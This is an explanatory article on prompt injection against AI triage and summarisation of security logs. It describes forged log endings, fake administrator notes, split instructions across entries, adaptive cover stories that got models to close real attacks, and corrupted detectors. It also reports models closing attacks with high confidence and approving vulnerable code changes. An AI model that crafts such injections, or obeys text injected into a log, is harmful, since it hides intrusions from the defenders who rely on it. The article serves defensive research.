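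Pandey and Bhujang give a clear example of the attack on summaries. A web address contained an obvious SQL injection, followed by a forged end to the logs and a benign verdict. The model's summary described "routine application traffic". An analyst who read this about the branch-office server would have no reason to open the record, where the 4.8-megabyte response would have revealed the attack.

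A monitoring program that searches the model's output for the word "benign" would miss every summary that simply leaves out the attack. The researchers found an explicit benign label in 0% of summaries for imitated structure, although the attack had corrupted 96% of summaries without defences. Their printed example does call the traffic benign, which is hard to reconcile with that count, so a word search might catch a few cases. A better check would start from the alert. If the rule reported a possible SQL injection, for example, the summary should mention it.

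Asking the model to explain its verdict may not help either. In *The Weight of Evidence*, a Microsoft presentation at DEF CON 34 in August 2026, Wilson altered one piece of evidence at a time in a triage agent's input. A single attacker-controlled field could change the verdict while the reasoning remained coherent. Wilson recommends that security teams monitor silent closures before unnecessary escalations, because nobody reviews an alert that the model has closed with a convincing explanation.

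The wording of the analyst's prompt also affects whether an injection succeeds. Nakajima combined false authority with imitated structure in the scheduled task described earlier and tested it 50 times with each of four models and four analyst prompts. A detailed prompt that asked for an answer in fixed JSON fields reduced the success rate to 12% on one model and 0% on the other three. With the three looser prompts, the same text worked on Qwen3-235B in 98% to 100% of trials. The JSON format may not be the only reason for the difference. The detailed prompt also listed signs of malicious tasks, and its sample answer set the field "suspicious" to true, which could have made the models more likely to report something suspicious.

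### How many entries the model reads

Most summarisers read several log entries at once, and other entries can dilute the injected text. Emerging Evaluations Project's *The blind sentinel* tested this on a system that searches a log collection for relevant entries and passes them to a model. The injected text, hidden in a user agent, was written to make the summary direct readers to the attacker's email address. It succeeded in 16.1% of 2,250 runs across five small open models.

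Results varied widely around that average. With one poisoned entry among ten, the attack worked in 60.4% of runs. With one among 50, the entry reached the model every time but the attack never worked. With one among 100, the search never returned the entry, so the 0% success rate doesn't show whether the models would have resisted it. In the smallest collection, repeating the poisoned entry lowered the success rate to 13.6%, perhaps because the repetition made the instruction look like noise.

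Relying on ordinary log entries to dilute the injected instructions would be unwise. An analyst investigating the branch server would narrow the search to one machine and a few minutes, leaving perhaps a dozen entries. The attacker's would be among them because they are the most relevant.

### Instructions split across entries

An attacker can also get around filters when a prompt contains several log entries. Karanjai, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs*, describe a method they call "context stitching", which breaks an instruction into fragments and puts each in a separate entry. A filter that checks entries one at a time finds only odd phrases, but the model reads all the fragments together and can assemble them.

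On the branch server, the attacker could send three requests within a few seconds, each with a fragment of a sentence in its user agent. The correlation rule would join the three records, so all the fragments would arrive in one prompt. The attack fails if a fragment is missing, for example because one request triggered no alert, or if the template drops repeated events. A filter that checks the finished prompt would be more likely to catch the attack, although other log text would still separate the fragments.

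The researchers tested split instructions as part of LogInject, a benchmark of 12,847 log entries, of which 2,569 contain injected text. They ran three production models against attacks with four goals: hiding activity, creating false alarms, extracting information and taking over the output. Without special defences, attacks succeeded in 83.4% of cases on average and up to 88.2%. Split instructions succeeded in 76.4% of cases, so splitting them lowers the success rate only a little. *Divide and Inject* (2026) examines whether agents can reassemble split instructions outside security work, in email, GitHub and Slack.

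Karanjai and colleagues then combined input filtering, a hardened prompt and output checks. This reduced successful attacks by 90.4% and left a success rate of 8.4%. But an attacker can send many requests. If each attempt had an independent 8.4% chance, ten attempts would have a 58% chance of at least one success. Real attempts aren't independent, since text that fails once will often fail again, and every attempt leaves another entry for defenders to find. Still, a low success rate per attempt offers limited protection when attempts take almost no effort.

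### What the attacker gains

Seymour's *Poisoning the SOC*, a Salesforce study presented at DEF CON 34, lists four uses for injected text: suppressing detections, starting decoy investigations, blocking analysis and triggering tool calls chosen by the attacker.

False authority suppresses a detection when it gets an alert labelled benign. Decoy investigations send analysts to the wrong place, such as the payroll workstation in LevelBlue's test. A decoy might be the better choice for a branch-office attacker who expects the company to notice the intrusion anyway, because it only has to delay the analysts for an hour or two.

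In blocked analysis, the model reaches no conclusion, which seems to have been the aim of the fake system messages in the North Korean spyware. But if unfinished cases go to a human, the attack draws attention to itself. Attacker-directed tool calls can do the most damage, but they require an agent with permission to act. SC Media reports that in the GhostJacking demonstration, a coding agent with access to Cloudflare changed a company's domain records after reading a user-agent string containing hidden instructions.

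Laboratory studies usually put the injected text straight into the prompt, but in a SOC the text must first get through parsing, renaming and shortening. Seymour also catalogued which attacker-controlled fields survive ingestion into a production SIEM, then tested whether text in each of them reached the agents and changed their behaviour. Where an attack fails matters to defenders, because a long field that the parser cuts after 100 characters may look safe until someone changes the parser's settings.

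### Why the studies disagree on direct overrides

Direct overrides flipped none of gpt-4o-mini's labels, but LevelBlue used plain instructions to change three models' summaries, and LogInject's attacks worked most of the time. The studies used different attack wording, models and definitions of success, all of which matter when comparing their results.

"Direct override" can describe very different requests. Pandey and Bhujang told the model to call an obvious attack benign, so it could comply only by contradicting the evidence. LevelBlue asked the model to change one address in an otherwise accurate summary. A model could comply and still produce a summary that looked normal, and nothing else in the log would contradict the new address.

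A test outside security shows the same pattern. In *When the Spec Sheet Lies*, Watson, Bücheler and Richards (2026) had five models turn industrial documents, such as safety data sheets and inspection notes, into standard forms. Direct overrides never worked on a Claude Sonnet model and worked in 30% of trials on GPT-4o. Instructions to replace correct information with false information worked in 45% of trials on the Claude model and 100% on GPT-4o. The researchers think these instructions look like the ordinary corrections people ask models to make all the time.

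The choice of model matters just as much. The overall rate for overrides in that study was 47.7%, which implies an average of about 70% for the three small open models, compared with 0% for Claude Sonnet. These rates probably overstate how often the injected text would work in a log, because half of the trials put it at the end of the user's own prompt, where it worked more often than inside a document.

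Wolf Solutions' *The Smarter the Model, the Easier to Fool* reports that override instructions in security logs succeeded against small models. It is an anonymous blog post with only eight injected events and few repeated runs, so its percentages mean little. But Cisco's eight-billion-parameter security model gave all eight events the lowest severity, in two identical runs. Several other models correctly described an attack and then rated it informational. A pipeline that reads only the severity field would have closed the alert.

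The same answer can be a success or a failure for the attacker, depending on how success is defined. Watson and colleagues searched the output for text that the injection had asked for. Suppose an injected instruction told the branch-office model to add a certain phrase and label the event benign, and the model added the phrase but reported the SQL injection. The attack would succeed if judged by the phrase but fail if judged by the label. LogInject's overall rate of 83.4% covers four goals, and only one of them, hiding activity, resembles getting a malicious log labelled benign. The rate for flipped labels could therefore be much lower.

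A model that resists every injection in one test can fail most of the time in another. *LogJack* (Shah, 2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 executed none of the commands injected into cloud logs, while Llama 3.3 70B executed up to 86.2%. But SC Media reports that GhostJacking succeeded in 90% of attempts against a coding agent running the same Sonnet model. A vendor's claim that its model resists prompt injection is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the wording of the injections and the task used in the test.

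### Tests of newer models

The most detailed results on log fields come from gpt-4o-mini, a small model that OpenAI released in July 2024 as a cheap alternative to its main model. Far stronger models are now available, and results in this area go out of date quickly. Pandey and Bhujang calibrated a simulated analyst on earlier research, and it predicted a 92% success rate for direct overrides, but the rate against the real model was 0%. The figures for false authority and imitated structure may be just as out of date.

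Newer models do better on average, but progress is uneven. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of general-purpose agents, measured attack success rates of 33.8% against GPT-4o-mini, 26.3% against GPT-5 and 12.6% against GPT-5.4. The rate against GPT-5-Nano, a smaller version of GPT-5, was only 8.4%. The most vulnerable model was a preview of Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, at 41.9%, even though it is much newer than GPT-4o-mini.

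Flash-Lite performed very differently in a security test from November 2026. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) simulated a company modelled on Google's published infrastructure, had language models triage its alerts, and told them to treat every field as untrusted data. Canale then added fixed strings to fields that an attacker could write to, including a request to classify the event as benign, the familiar phrase about ignoring instructions, and a fake tool call. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite closed one case because of the added text, while Gemini 4, Google's current leading model, closed none.

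Canale compared the same cases with and without the strings, so the count excludes alerts that the model would have closed anyway. This matters a great deal for Flash-Lite, which in another of Canale's experiments closed 19 of 46 attack cases that contained no injected text. Counting every closed alert would have attributed such mistakes to the injected text.

The contrast between the two benchmarks suggests that Flash-Lite resisted these particular strings on this task but is not generally immune to prompt injection. The examples Canale lists don't include a forged note from an administrator, which was the most effective wording against gpt-4o-mini's labels. The test also covered only Google's models. Still, the results support the view that obvious commands are now a poor way to attack a well-instructed triage model.

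Price will keep smaller models in use for some time, however. In Canale's main triage comparison, Gemini 4 cost about ten times as much as Flash-Lite for the same alerts and took 6.1 seconds per alert, compared with 0.9 for Flash-Lite. A SOC with thousands of alerts a day has good reason to have the cheaper model read them first. If it does, that model's resistance to injected text determines which alerts reach the better model.

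## False explanations that contain no instructions

The strings that Gemini 4 ignored in Canale's test were commands. The branch-office attacker's cover story consists of a testing firm's name and the ticket number of a test scheduled for that morning. Because it contains no commands, a model that refuses every instruction in a log may still treat it as true. If it were true, closing the alert would be correct, because companies do hire people to attack their servers. The forged administrator's notes that worked so well for Pandey and Bhujang are a borderline case, since they combine a claim about the event with a decision on it.

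The weight this claim deserves depends on how often honest testers and attackers each make it. As an invented example, suppose the other evidence makes an attack nine times as likely as a test. If half of all testers label their requests as tests and only one attacker in a hundred does, the label should lower the probability of an attack from 90% to about 15%. If attackers learn that a model reads the label and half of them add it too, the probability should stay at 90%. A language model was probably trained on text in which most such labels were true, so it is likely to give the label too much weight once attackers start copying it.

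Canale's instruction to treat every field as untrusted data doesn't help against a cover story, because the story is data, and a model can weigh it as evidence without breaking the rule. The same prompt included an accurate warning that legitimate activity often looks suspicious, with examples such as engineers using emergency access during an incident. Without this warning, the models might have raised more false alarms, but it also describes the sort of excuse an attacker would invent.

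Defences that separate instructions from data have the same gap. In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested untrusted text that imitates trusted data, such as an email whose body seems to contain a second email from a known sender. Against state-of-the-art agent defences, injected instructions succeeded in at most 0.7% of cases, while forged data succeeded in up to 50%. A cover story is simpler than these forgeries because it stays in its own field and doesn't imitate any format.

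### Attacks lost without any cover story

Models dismiss some attacks during triage even when nobody lies to them. In Canale's simulated company, detectors combined weak signals about the same person, device or service into alerts. The model received each alert with up to 25 of the events behind it and some context, such as a person's role, usual working hours and on-call status. It could answer "malicious", "benign" or "needs review". A "benign" answer with a stated confidence of at least 0.7 closed the alert.

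The detectors found 39 of the 73 attacks in the scored part of the run, which lasted a day and a half. Both Gemini models closed about 90% of the false alarms, cutting them from 32.7 a day to 2.7 with Flash-Lite and 3.3 with Gemini 4. But of the 59 alerts in which the model could see part of an attack, Flash-Lite closed 31 and Gemini 4 closed 21.

An attack can set off several alerts, so closing one of them may do no harm. Canale therefore also counted lost cases, which are detected attacks whose alerts the model had all closed, leaving none in the human analysts' queue. Flash-Lite lost 17 of the 39 detected attacks (44%) and Gemini 4 lost 12 (31%), while the models spared the analysts about 30 false alarms a day. The simulated company had 200 employees and about 49 attacks a day, far more attacks than a real company would have, so the daily counts would be very different in practice.

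No answer cited an event that was missing from the prompt, so invented evidence was not the cause. A repeated run also gave the same verdict on every alert. Missing facts seem to have mattered more. When Canale removed the context about people and devices, the share of all attacks that reached analysts after Flash-Lite's triage fell from 30% to 21%. When the model could use tools to look up more events and context, the share rose to 47%, but false alarms also rose to 18.7 a day.

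### An attacker who retries

The fixed commands that barely changed either model's verdicts may even have backfired. Flash-Lite kept three cases open that it would otherwise have closed, and Gemini 4 called cases with injected text malicious. Canale puts the background rate of changed verdicts at about 10%, so Flash-Lite's few changes in either direction may be due to chance.

The next test used an adaptive attacker, one that revises each attempt using some result of the previous one. Flash-Lite also played this role. It wrote text for fields that an attacker legitimately controls, such as a command line, the path of the attacker's own program, a user agent or the justification for emergency access. It received only the verdict before trying again. An attempt succeeded if the target model closed the case.

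Canale found 46 attack cases with at least one such field. A budget limit stopped the Gemini 4 test after 28 cases, with four attempts per case. The percentages below exclude cases that the model had already closed without injection.

| | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Gemini 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Attackable cases | 46 | 28 |
| Closed without injection | 19 | 4 |
| Cases left to attack | 27 | 24 |
| Closed after one attempt | 22% | 17% |
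| Closed within four attempts | 37% | 17% |
| Closed within eight attempts | 56% | Not tested |
| Closed with a policy gate | 30% within eight | 8% within four |

The policy gate, a set of fixed rules outside the model, allowed a case to be closed only if the model's stated confidence was at least 0.9 and the detectors' risk score was below 0.9. Without the gate, Flash-Lite closed 34 of its 46 cases, including the 19 it closed without the attacker's influence.

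Gemini 4 looks much better, since the extra attempts gained the attacker nothing. But its 17% rate is only four of 24 cases, which is compatible with a true rate from about 5% to 37%. The attacker was also a small model, and a person who knew the company might write better stories. On the other hand, more than 80% of the attempts made the target call the case malicious, and a real attacker would rarely see the verdict. The attacks were also simulated, so nobody had to make a renamed program or an altered command line work.

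The successful strings that Canale published read like ordinary workplace notes. One program's name included a ticket number and a claim that the operations team had authorised a debugging session for an urgent repair. Another string presented a shell opened inside a service as a health check. The justification given to Gemini 4 for emergency access was routine maintenance, with a note that someone had notified the on-call security team over Slack. Gemini 4 also closed a case in which a program read stored credentials under a name that suggested a permissions check, and that explanation got past the gate. All six published examples worked on the first attempt.

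### Deceived, or short of facts?

It may be unfair to say the model was fooled, because nothing in the context it received could confirm or refute a Slack message. A human reading the same prompt would not have known either. The ambiguity was a good reason not to call the case malicious, but the model should have answered "needs review" instead of closing the case with high confidence.

The error is harder to excuse in the health-check case. In Canale's simulation, this kind of attack opens a shell that takes its input from a network connection, then runs commands to explore the system. Health checks don't normally do that. If those events were among the 25 in the prompt, the model gave more weight to a plausible command line than to evidence that contradicted it.

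Code review offers a cleaner test because a reviewer can check a false claim against the code. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) asked models to find flaws in C and C++ functions and gave them notes from an analysis program, some of which were false. False notes that a safety check existed lowered the detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points compared with true notes about the same operations. False notes that a check was missing never significantly lowered accuracy, because the models looked for the check and found it. A replication on seven more models confirmed the asymmetry.

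Those models could have checked the assurances but often didn't, so ambiguity can't be the whole explanation. A cover story is an assurance, the kind of claim the models checked less. The comparison is imperfect because a model has more reason to trust an analysis tool than a stranger's user agent.

In *ALIBI*, Wu and Nita-Rotaru (2026) tested a stronger instruction that tells the model to disbelieve such text. Their attacker added comments to flawed code, claiming for example that another part of the program made it safe or that an analysis tool had proved it safe. After up to five rounds of revision, these comments made each of four detectors miss at least 91% of the flaws it had previously caught. The researchers then told the detectors to treat all comments as untrusted and base their verdicts only on the code. The attack still succeeded more than 90% of the time against three detectors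 and 42% of the time against the fourth. The detectors often cited the instruction but still accepted the claim.

These rates are much higher than Canale's, probably because the attacker could read each detector's reasoning and the detectors ran on older or small models, such as GPT-4o. Tailoring the comments mattered a great deal, since a single fixed comment saying that the variable was safe succeeded in only 3% to 17% of cases.

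Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agrees Too Much*, found the same pattern in Claude Code and CodeRabbit, two review tools that real software projects use. They proposed changes that brought back 33 old vulnerabilities. Fixed claims of expertise or correctness produced no gain that held up in repeated runs, and sometimes made the reviewer more suspicious. When a model revised the descriptions after each rejection, 32 of the 33 changes were approved, including one that was described with a fake mathematical proof and that the reviewer scored 10 out of 10 for security. Resubmitting rejected changes without revision got far fewer approved, so luck doesn't explain the result. Canale reports no comparable control using neutral text, so it is unclear how many of the triage closures would have happened with any change of wording.

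The one vulnerability that failed contained a call to `eval()`, a function that runs text as code. CodeRabbit flagged the call in every round, whatever the description said.

### Checking the branch-office story

The branch-office prompt says nothing about scheduled tests, so no amount of careful reading will settle whether the attacker's story is true. The company's other systems could settle it:

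| Claim | Where to check it | How an attacker could get around the check |
|---|---|---|
| A test is scheduled for this morning | Change calendar, which lists approved work by system and time | Add an entry from a stolen employee account, or attack during a real test |
| It has a ticket number | Ticket system: who approved it, and for which server | Open a ticket by email and quote its number |
| The request comes from the testing firm | Addresses that the firm registered before the test | Break into the firm's network |
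| The security team knows about it | On-call list, followed by a call | Take over the account of the person on call, if the "call" is a chat message |

The destination address is probably the most useful thing to check. The server sent 4.8 megabytes to 203.0.113.24, and the attacker had to control that address, or something on the route to it, to receive the orders. A matching address would link this request to the approved test, which a calendar entry alone can't do. Even if the address matches, someone should ask why a tester needed every customer's order.

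An empty calendar is weaker evidence than a contradictory one, because people often start urgent repairs before they record them. The sensible response is to keep the alert open and call whoever is on call. One of Canale's detection rules does a check of this kind, looking for emergency access without a page (an automatic call to an engineer) in the previous hour. An attacker can't trigger a page by writing a better justification, but might trigger one by causing a small outage first.

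False explanations that appeal to a trusted process seem especially effective. *SEVRA-BENCH* (Melo, Fogliato and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes claims that a code reviewer can check in the submitted change from claims that rest on outside evidence. In preliminary tests, claims of prior approval were among those that most often got past at least one of two small models, while the models caught most changes presented as a simple tidy-up.

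Checking the story can make matters worse if the attacker can write to the place where the model looks. Many ticket systems turn any incoming email into a ticket and reply with its number. The attacker could email the company the day before, then quote the ticket number in the user agent. If the model checked only whether the ticket exists, an independent source would seem to confirm the story.

The check has to establish who approved the ticket, and the model may get this wrong if it reads the ticket's full text. Choi and colleagues wrote a GitHub comment containing text that looked like a separate comment from a project maintainer, and coding agents ran the attacker's commands. In their tests of six models, similar forgeries in JSON worked 31% to 43% of the time. An ordinary program could instead compare the approver, server and time window, and give the model only the result.

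### How people handle such stories

People fall for cover stories too. Melo and colleagues cite a documented case in which a reviewer worried that a change would leak sensitive data, and the developer got the concern dismissed by saying the design was deliberate. Alexopoulos and colleagues mention the XZ Utils backdoor, which a trusted maintainer hid in what looked like routine maintenance, and an experiment in which University of Minnesota researchers got some deliberately flawed patches past Linux kernel reviewers. These cases became known because the deception worked, at least for a while, so they are little evidence of how often reviewers see through it. No study seems to have directly compared analysts and models on the same alerts and cover stories.

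The closest evidence from a working SOC concerns ordinary tickets. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes an AI "Companion" that drafts verdicts for analysts. The Companion and the analysts disagreed outright on seven tickets, all of which the Companion had labeled "malicious" and the analysts closed as benign. Only one of the seven was a clear error by the Companion. In the others, the analysts interpreted the same evidence differently because the network had already dropped the traffic. Human analysts therefore also close alerts because of a reassuring explanation, although here the explanation came from a record of what the network did, not from the suspect.

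On 12 other tickets, the analysts added details about the device, user or payload by hand because the Companion's tools had not supplied them. The main advantage people have over a triage model may be that they can open another system or call a colleague, while a model without tools has to decide from the prompt. An analyst with thousands of alerts to get through may not seek out the missing details either.

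## When detectors and agents contradict each other

Giving a triage model access to a second system helps only if the model can cope when the two systems disagree. In the original branch-office alert, all three sensors indicated an attack. Suppose instead that the endpoint sensor reports normal activity on the server, while the network detector and the web sensor report SQL injection. The attack may have failed, the endpoint sensor may have missed it, or the attacker may have taken over the server and falsified the sensor's report.

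### How contradictions arise

Many contradictions come from ordinary errors rather than deception. Zhu, Shi and colleagues, in *Measuring and Modeling the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines*, had 65 antivirus engines rescan 14,423 files on VirusTotal every day for more than a year, starting in August 2018. Fewer than one file in ten went the whole period without any engine changing its label. Engines reversed more than half of their label changes the next day. Engine updates were the main cause of label changes, but 15% of changes occurred with the engine's version and update date unchanged.

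Detectors can also disagree because they observe different things. If the application blocks the injection, the network detector's "attack pattern found" and the endpoint sensor's "normal activity" are both correct. These findings contradict each other only when a template reduces them to "malicious" and "benign", so it's worth keeping the original findings in the prompt.

Delay is another cause. The database program started its command shell two seconds after the request, so a model that queries the endpoint sensor one second after the request will find nothing. Finally, the attacker may have forged the report, and in the prompt a forgery can look the same as a real detection failure or a late record.

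As with injected text, the attacker may want the model to miss an attack, raise a false alarm or fail to decide. Indecision is enough if undecided cases wait in a queue long enough for the attacker to copy the order database.

### Weighing three reports

How much each report should count depends on its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of getting that report during an attack divided by the probability of getting it during harmless activity. Each report multiplies the odds of an attack by its ratio. To use invented figures, suppose one in 100 alerts like this one is a real attack, so the odds start at 1 to 99. If the network detector flags 90% of attacks and 5% of harmless requests, a "malicious" verdict from it has a ratio of 0.90/0.05, or 18. If the web sensor flags 70% of attacks and 10% of harmless requests, a flag from it has a ratio of 7.

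The endpoint sensor detects 80% of attacks and raises false alarms in 10% of harmless cases. So it reports "benign" in 20% of attacks and 90% of harmless cases, a ratio of 0.2/0.9.

| Evidence so far | Odds of an attack | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| No reports | 1 to 99 | 1% |
| Network detector: malicious | 18 to 99 | 15% |
| Web sensor: malicious | 126 to 99 | 56% |
| Endpoint sensor: benign, never under attacker control | 28 to 99 | 22% |
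| Same report, sensor controlled in half of attacks | 84 to 99 | 46% |
| Same report, sensor controlled in every attack | 140 to 99 | 59% |

Because attacks are rare, reports from two fairly good detectors raise the probability that an alert is an attack to only slightly above one half. If only one alert in 10,000 were an attack, the same two reports would give a probability of 1.2%. Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* identifies the rarity of attacks as the reason false alarms, more than missed attacks, limit the usefulness of intrusion detectors.

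The last two rows show what happens when attackers control the endpoint sensor. If they control it in half of all attacks, it reports "benign" in all of those and in 20% of the others, or 60% of attacks. The ratio rises to 0.6/0.9 and the probability to 46%. At 87.5% control the ratio is exactly 1, so the report doesn't change the probability of an attack. If attackers always control the sensor, "benign" is very slight evidence of an attack, because the sensor reports it in every attack but only 90% of the time when there is no attack.

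No SOC knows how often attackers control its sensors, so the figure of one half is a guess. But the calculation shows that the question to ask about a reassuring report is how easily an attacker could have produced it. Ordinary tests of the endpoint sensor's accuracy provide little information about this.

Multiplying the ratios also assumes that the detectors err independently. Among harmless requests, for instance, a false alarm from one must not make a false alarm from another more likely. This is doubtful for the network detector and the web sensor, because both examine the text of the request and a harmless customer's odd punctuation could set off both. If the web sensor only repeated the network detector's answer, it would add no evidence, and the probability would be 15% before a genuine "benign" verdict from the endpoint sensor and 4% after it.

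Even a 22% chance of an attack would be too high to justify closing the alert. If missing an attack is 20 times as bad as checking a harmless alert, the SOC should check any alert with more than about a 5% chance of being an attack. A model that picks the more likely answer will close many alerts that the SOC should check.

### Votes and shared weaknesses

A majority vote ignores how strong each report is. On the branch server, the vote is two to one for "malicious", which is the safer answer. But an attacker who takes over the server early enough controls both of its sensors, and therefore two of the three votes.

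Majority voting works well when detectors err independently. If three such detectors are each right 90% of the time, the majority is wrong in only 2.8% of cases. But if 5% of attacks use an encoding that none of the detectors can read, all three will miss those attacks, and adding more detectors with the same gap won't help.

*Odds Law* (2026) proves a general version of this. As the number of voters grows, the majority's error rate approaches the probability that circumstances make each voter more likely to be wrong than right. The paper also gives an effective committee size of n / (1 + (n − 1)γ), where n is the number of voters and γ measures how strongly their votes are correlated. With γ at 0.2, ten detectors are equivalent to about 3.6 independent ones, and no number of detectors is equivalent to more than five.

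Real detectors do share weaknesses. *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* (2026) tested combinations of machine-learning network detectors against attack samples altered to fool another model. The attacks succeeded against a majority vote 60% of the time. Averaging the detectors' probabilities reduced this to 55%, and training a further model to combine their answers reduced it to 52%. Zhu and colleagues found groups of antivirus engines that agreed very often, and warned against counting the engines in such a group separately.

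*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models make similar mistakes, so a SOC that asks three leading models for a verdict gets less evidence than three independent opinions would provide.

CORTEX, the multi-agent triage system, escalates an alert if any of its investigations finds a reason to, rather than taking a majority vote. An attacker must then suppress every finding to prevent escalation, but can create false alarms by falsifying a single source. Requiring a few votes is a compromise. For ordinary files, Zhu and colleagues got a good balance when the threshold for flagging a file as malware was anywhere from two to 15 of the 65 engines. Requiring unanimous agreement among nine reputable engines missed about half of the malware.

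### Four detectors, some of them corrupted

Language models could in principle do better than a vote, since they can consider where each report comes from. Zhang (2026) tested this in *When AI Investigators Cannot Trust Their Tools*, using a corrected version of CIC-IDS2017, a public collection of network traffic recorded in a laboratory in 2017. Each item is a flow, a statistical summary of one connection between computers. Each flow is either benign or belongs to one of five attack families: port scanning, password guessing, botnet traffic and two kinds of denial of service, which overload a server with traffic from one machine or from many.

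Four detectors classified every flow. A random forest and XGBoost, which both combine many decision trees, were almost perfect. A small decision tree, used to represent a rule-based system, was right 99.3% of the time. An anomaly detector, which could label flows only as "benign" or "anomalous", was the least accurate, at 81.3%.

Zhang then falsified the output of up to three detectors at a time. The corrupted detectors all gave the same wrong answer, labeling attacks as benign and benign traffic as a randomly chosen attack. Zhang copied their stated confidence from cases they had classified correctly, so it did not reveal the corruption. In some runs, the same detectors stayed corrupted for a whole block of flows, as if an intruder had taken them over. In others, the corrupted detectors changed from flow to flow.

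A language model received the four answers, with each detector's type, training data and confidence, and had to name the family or abstain and leave the case to a human. The main tests used two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. With one corrupted detector, Qwen's accuracy fell from 100% to between 64% and 72%, and Llama's from 97% to between 50% and 54%. With three corrupted detectors, neither model got more than 8% right.

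With up to two detectors corrupted, most of these errors were abstentions, which may be the right response when two detectors contradict the other two. With three corrupted, the models gave the falsified answer for about half of the flows. But they also abstained without any tampering. On 300 flows where the uncorrupted detectors disagreed, a vote weighted by each detector's past accuracy was right at least 99% of the time. Llama abstained on 63% of these flows, and asking it to reason step by step reduced its accuracy from 37% to 23%.

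The models' explanations suggest that they mostly counted detectors. When they abstained on corrupted evidence, 94% of the explanations mentioned the conflict, even when three of the four detectors agreed. When they accepted a false answer, 95% of the explanations mentioned how many detectors supported it, a number that an attacker can control by corrupting several detectors.

### What a confident wrong detector does

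Zhang also corrupted one detector and varied only its stated confidence. No model accepted the wrong answer in more than 9% of cases at any confidence level. Higher confidence instead made the models abstain more often. Qwen2.5-7B abstained on 1% of flows when the corrupted detector reported a confidence of 0.5 and on 13% when it reported 0.99. When the detector reported confidences copied from its correct answers, often above 0.99, the model abstained on 25% to 34%. The larger 14-billion-parameter version abstained more often at every level.

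A single falsified detector can therefore leave these models unable to decide, even without persuading them of anything. A human who reviews the case promptly may well find the attack, but an attacker who can cause hundreds of undecided cases will make the queue too long for prompt review.

### Checking against evidence the detectors can't change

Zhang's remedy, Conflict-Aware Evidence Verification, treats the detectors' answers as candidates and tests them against the traffic itself. It works as follows:

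1. A program counts how many detectors support each family and ignores their stated confidence. "Anomalous" counts as support for every attack family.
2. It computes the conflict, C = 1 − (number of detectors supporting the leading family ÷ 4).
3. It compares the flow with up to 20,000 known flows from each family. A family's trust score is the distance to the nearest known flow of any other family, divided by the distance to the nearest known flow of this one. A score above 1 means that the flow resembles this family most.
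4. If C is no more than 0.25 and the comparison supports the winner of the vote, the program accepts that answer without calling a language model. Otherwise it passes the case on.
5. In the version with a fixed rule, the program then picks whichever of the two leading candidates has the higher trust score, provided that the score exceeds 1, and otherwise abstains. In the other version, a language model decides. It sees the detectors' answers, their measured accuracy and the trust scores, along with a warning that agreement is not proof.

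Suppose three corrupted detectors label a password-guessing attack benign and the random forest identifies it correctly. The conflict is only 0.25, so the vote alone would let the attack through. But the flow is closest to known password-guessing traffic, so the program passes the case on, and the fixed rule picks the right attack family.

The table gives the share of flows each method classified correctly, counting abstentions as errors. The two figures in each range come from lasting and changing corruption.

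| Method | No detector corrupted | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 100% | 71–72% | 28–31% | 0% |
| Vote weighted by stated confidence | 100% | 99% | 45–46% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B alone | 100% | 64–72% | 29–34% | 7–8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B alone | 97% | 50–54% | 16–21% | 0% |
| Accuracy-weighted vote, comparison as fifth voter | 100% | 100% | 86–87% | 53–54% |
| Verification, fixed rule | 100% | 100% | 100% | 80–83% |
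| Verification, Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 100% | 91–92% | 87–88% |
| Verification, Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 100% | 89–90% | 84% |
| Comparison with known flows alone | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The last row shows that the comparison with known flows was right every time by itself, so this test can't show that the full procedure is better than trusting the comparison alone. The test does show that a good independent check is more useful for testing the detectors' answers than as one more vote, because three corrupted detectors can outvote it.

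The fixed rule beat the language models when two detectors were corrupted. With three corrupted detectors, the rule abstained when the comparison supported neither leading candidate, and Qwen did somewhat better by making a decision. Llama's advantage over the rule was too small to be statistically significant. A SOC could therefore apply the rule first and use a model only when the rule abstains.

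### More information made the verdicts worse

An earlier version of the procedure also weighted detectors by their estimated reliability and showed the model which traffic features had most influenced one of them. Zhang removed parts of this version one at a time, with the same two detectors corrupted throughout a block. Without the reliability weights, the fixed rule's accuracy rose from 77% to 100%. Without the feature list, the language model's accuracy rose from 77% to 96%. Removing the comparison with known flows reduced both accuracies to 42%.

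The weights did harm because the program estimated reliability from how often the detectors agreed. It therefore rated two detectors that always gave the same wrong answer as almost perfectly reliable. The true family was among the top two candidates for only 60% of flows, compared with 99.5% with equal weights. There was a similar problem with summaries in a pilot. When the prompt included an overall probability calculated from the detectors' answers, the model followed a corrupted majority of three on nearly every flow.

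Most of the remaining errors came from misreading the comparison. In the earlier version, the language models accepted the false answer for 307 of the flows that reached them. The comparison pointed to the true family in all 307 cases, but 88% of the explanations cited it as support for the wrong one. The simpler version produced only 100 such errors, 94 of them from Llama, and they followed the same pattern. The fixed rule, which used the same number, never made this mistake.

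Zhang then rewrote the prompt for the earlier version to state explicitly which family the comparison supported and to require the model to repeat this before giving a verdict. Qwen's accuracy rose to 100% in every condition and Llama's to at least 94%. Because failures in the test data prompted this change, Zhang treats the result as a hypothesis, though trying the change would take little effort.

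### When the independent check is wrong

A perfect independent check is unlikely outside a laboratory. Zhang simulated a worse one by mislabeling 5% to 30% of the known flows, which reduced the comparison's own accuracy to between 90% and 59%. With no more than one corrupted detector, the verification procedure became about as inaccurate as the comparison and even overruled four correct detectors. Using the comparison as a fifth voter kept accuracy at 98% or more, because the detectors outvoted its mistakes.

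With two or three corrupted detectors, the order reversed, and verification with a language model beat the extra voter. At three, the share of flows that verification got right fell from 81% to 52% as the labels got worse, while the extra voter's share fell from 27% to 7%. The better design therefore depends on how often several detectors fail together. That is probably rare on an ordinary day, which favours the extra voter, but a SOC also has to plan for an intruder who controls several detectors.

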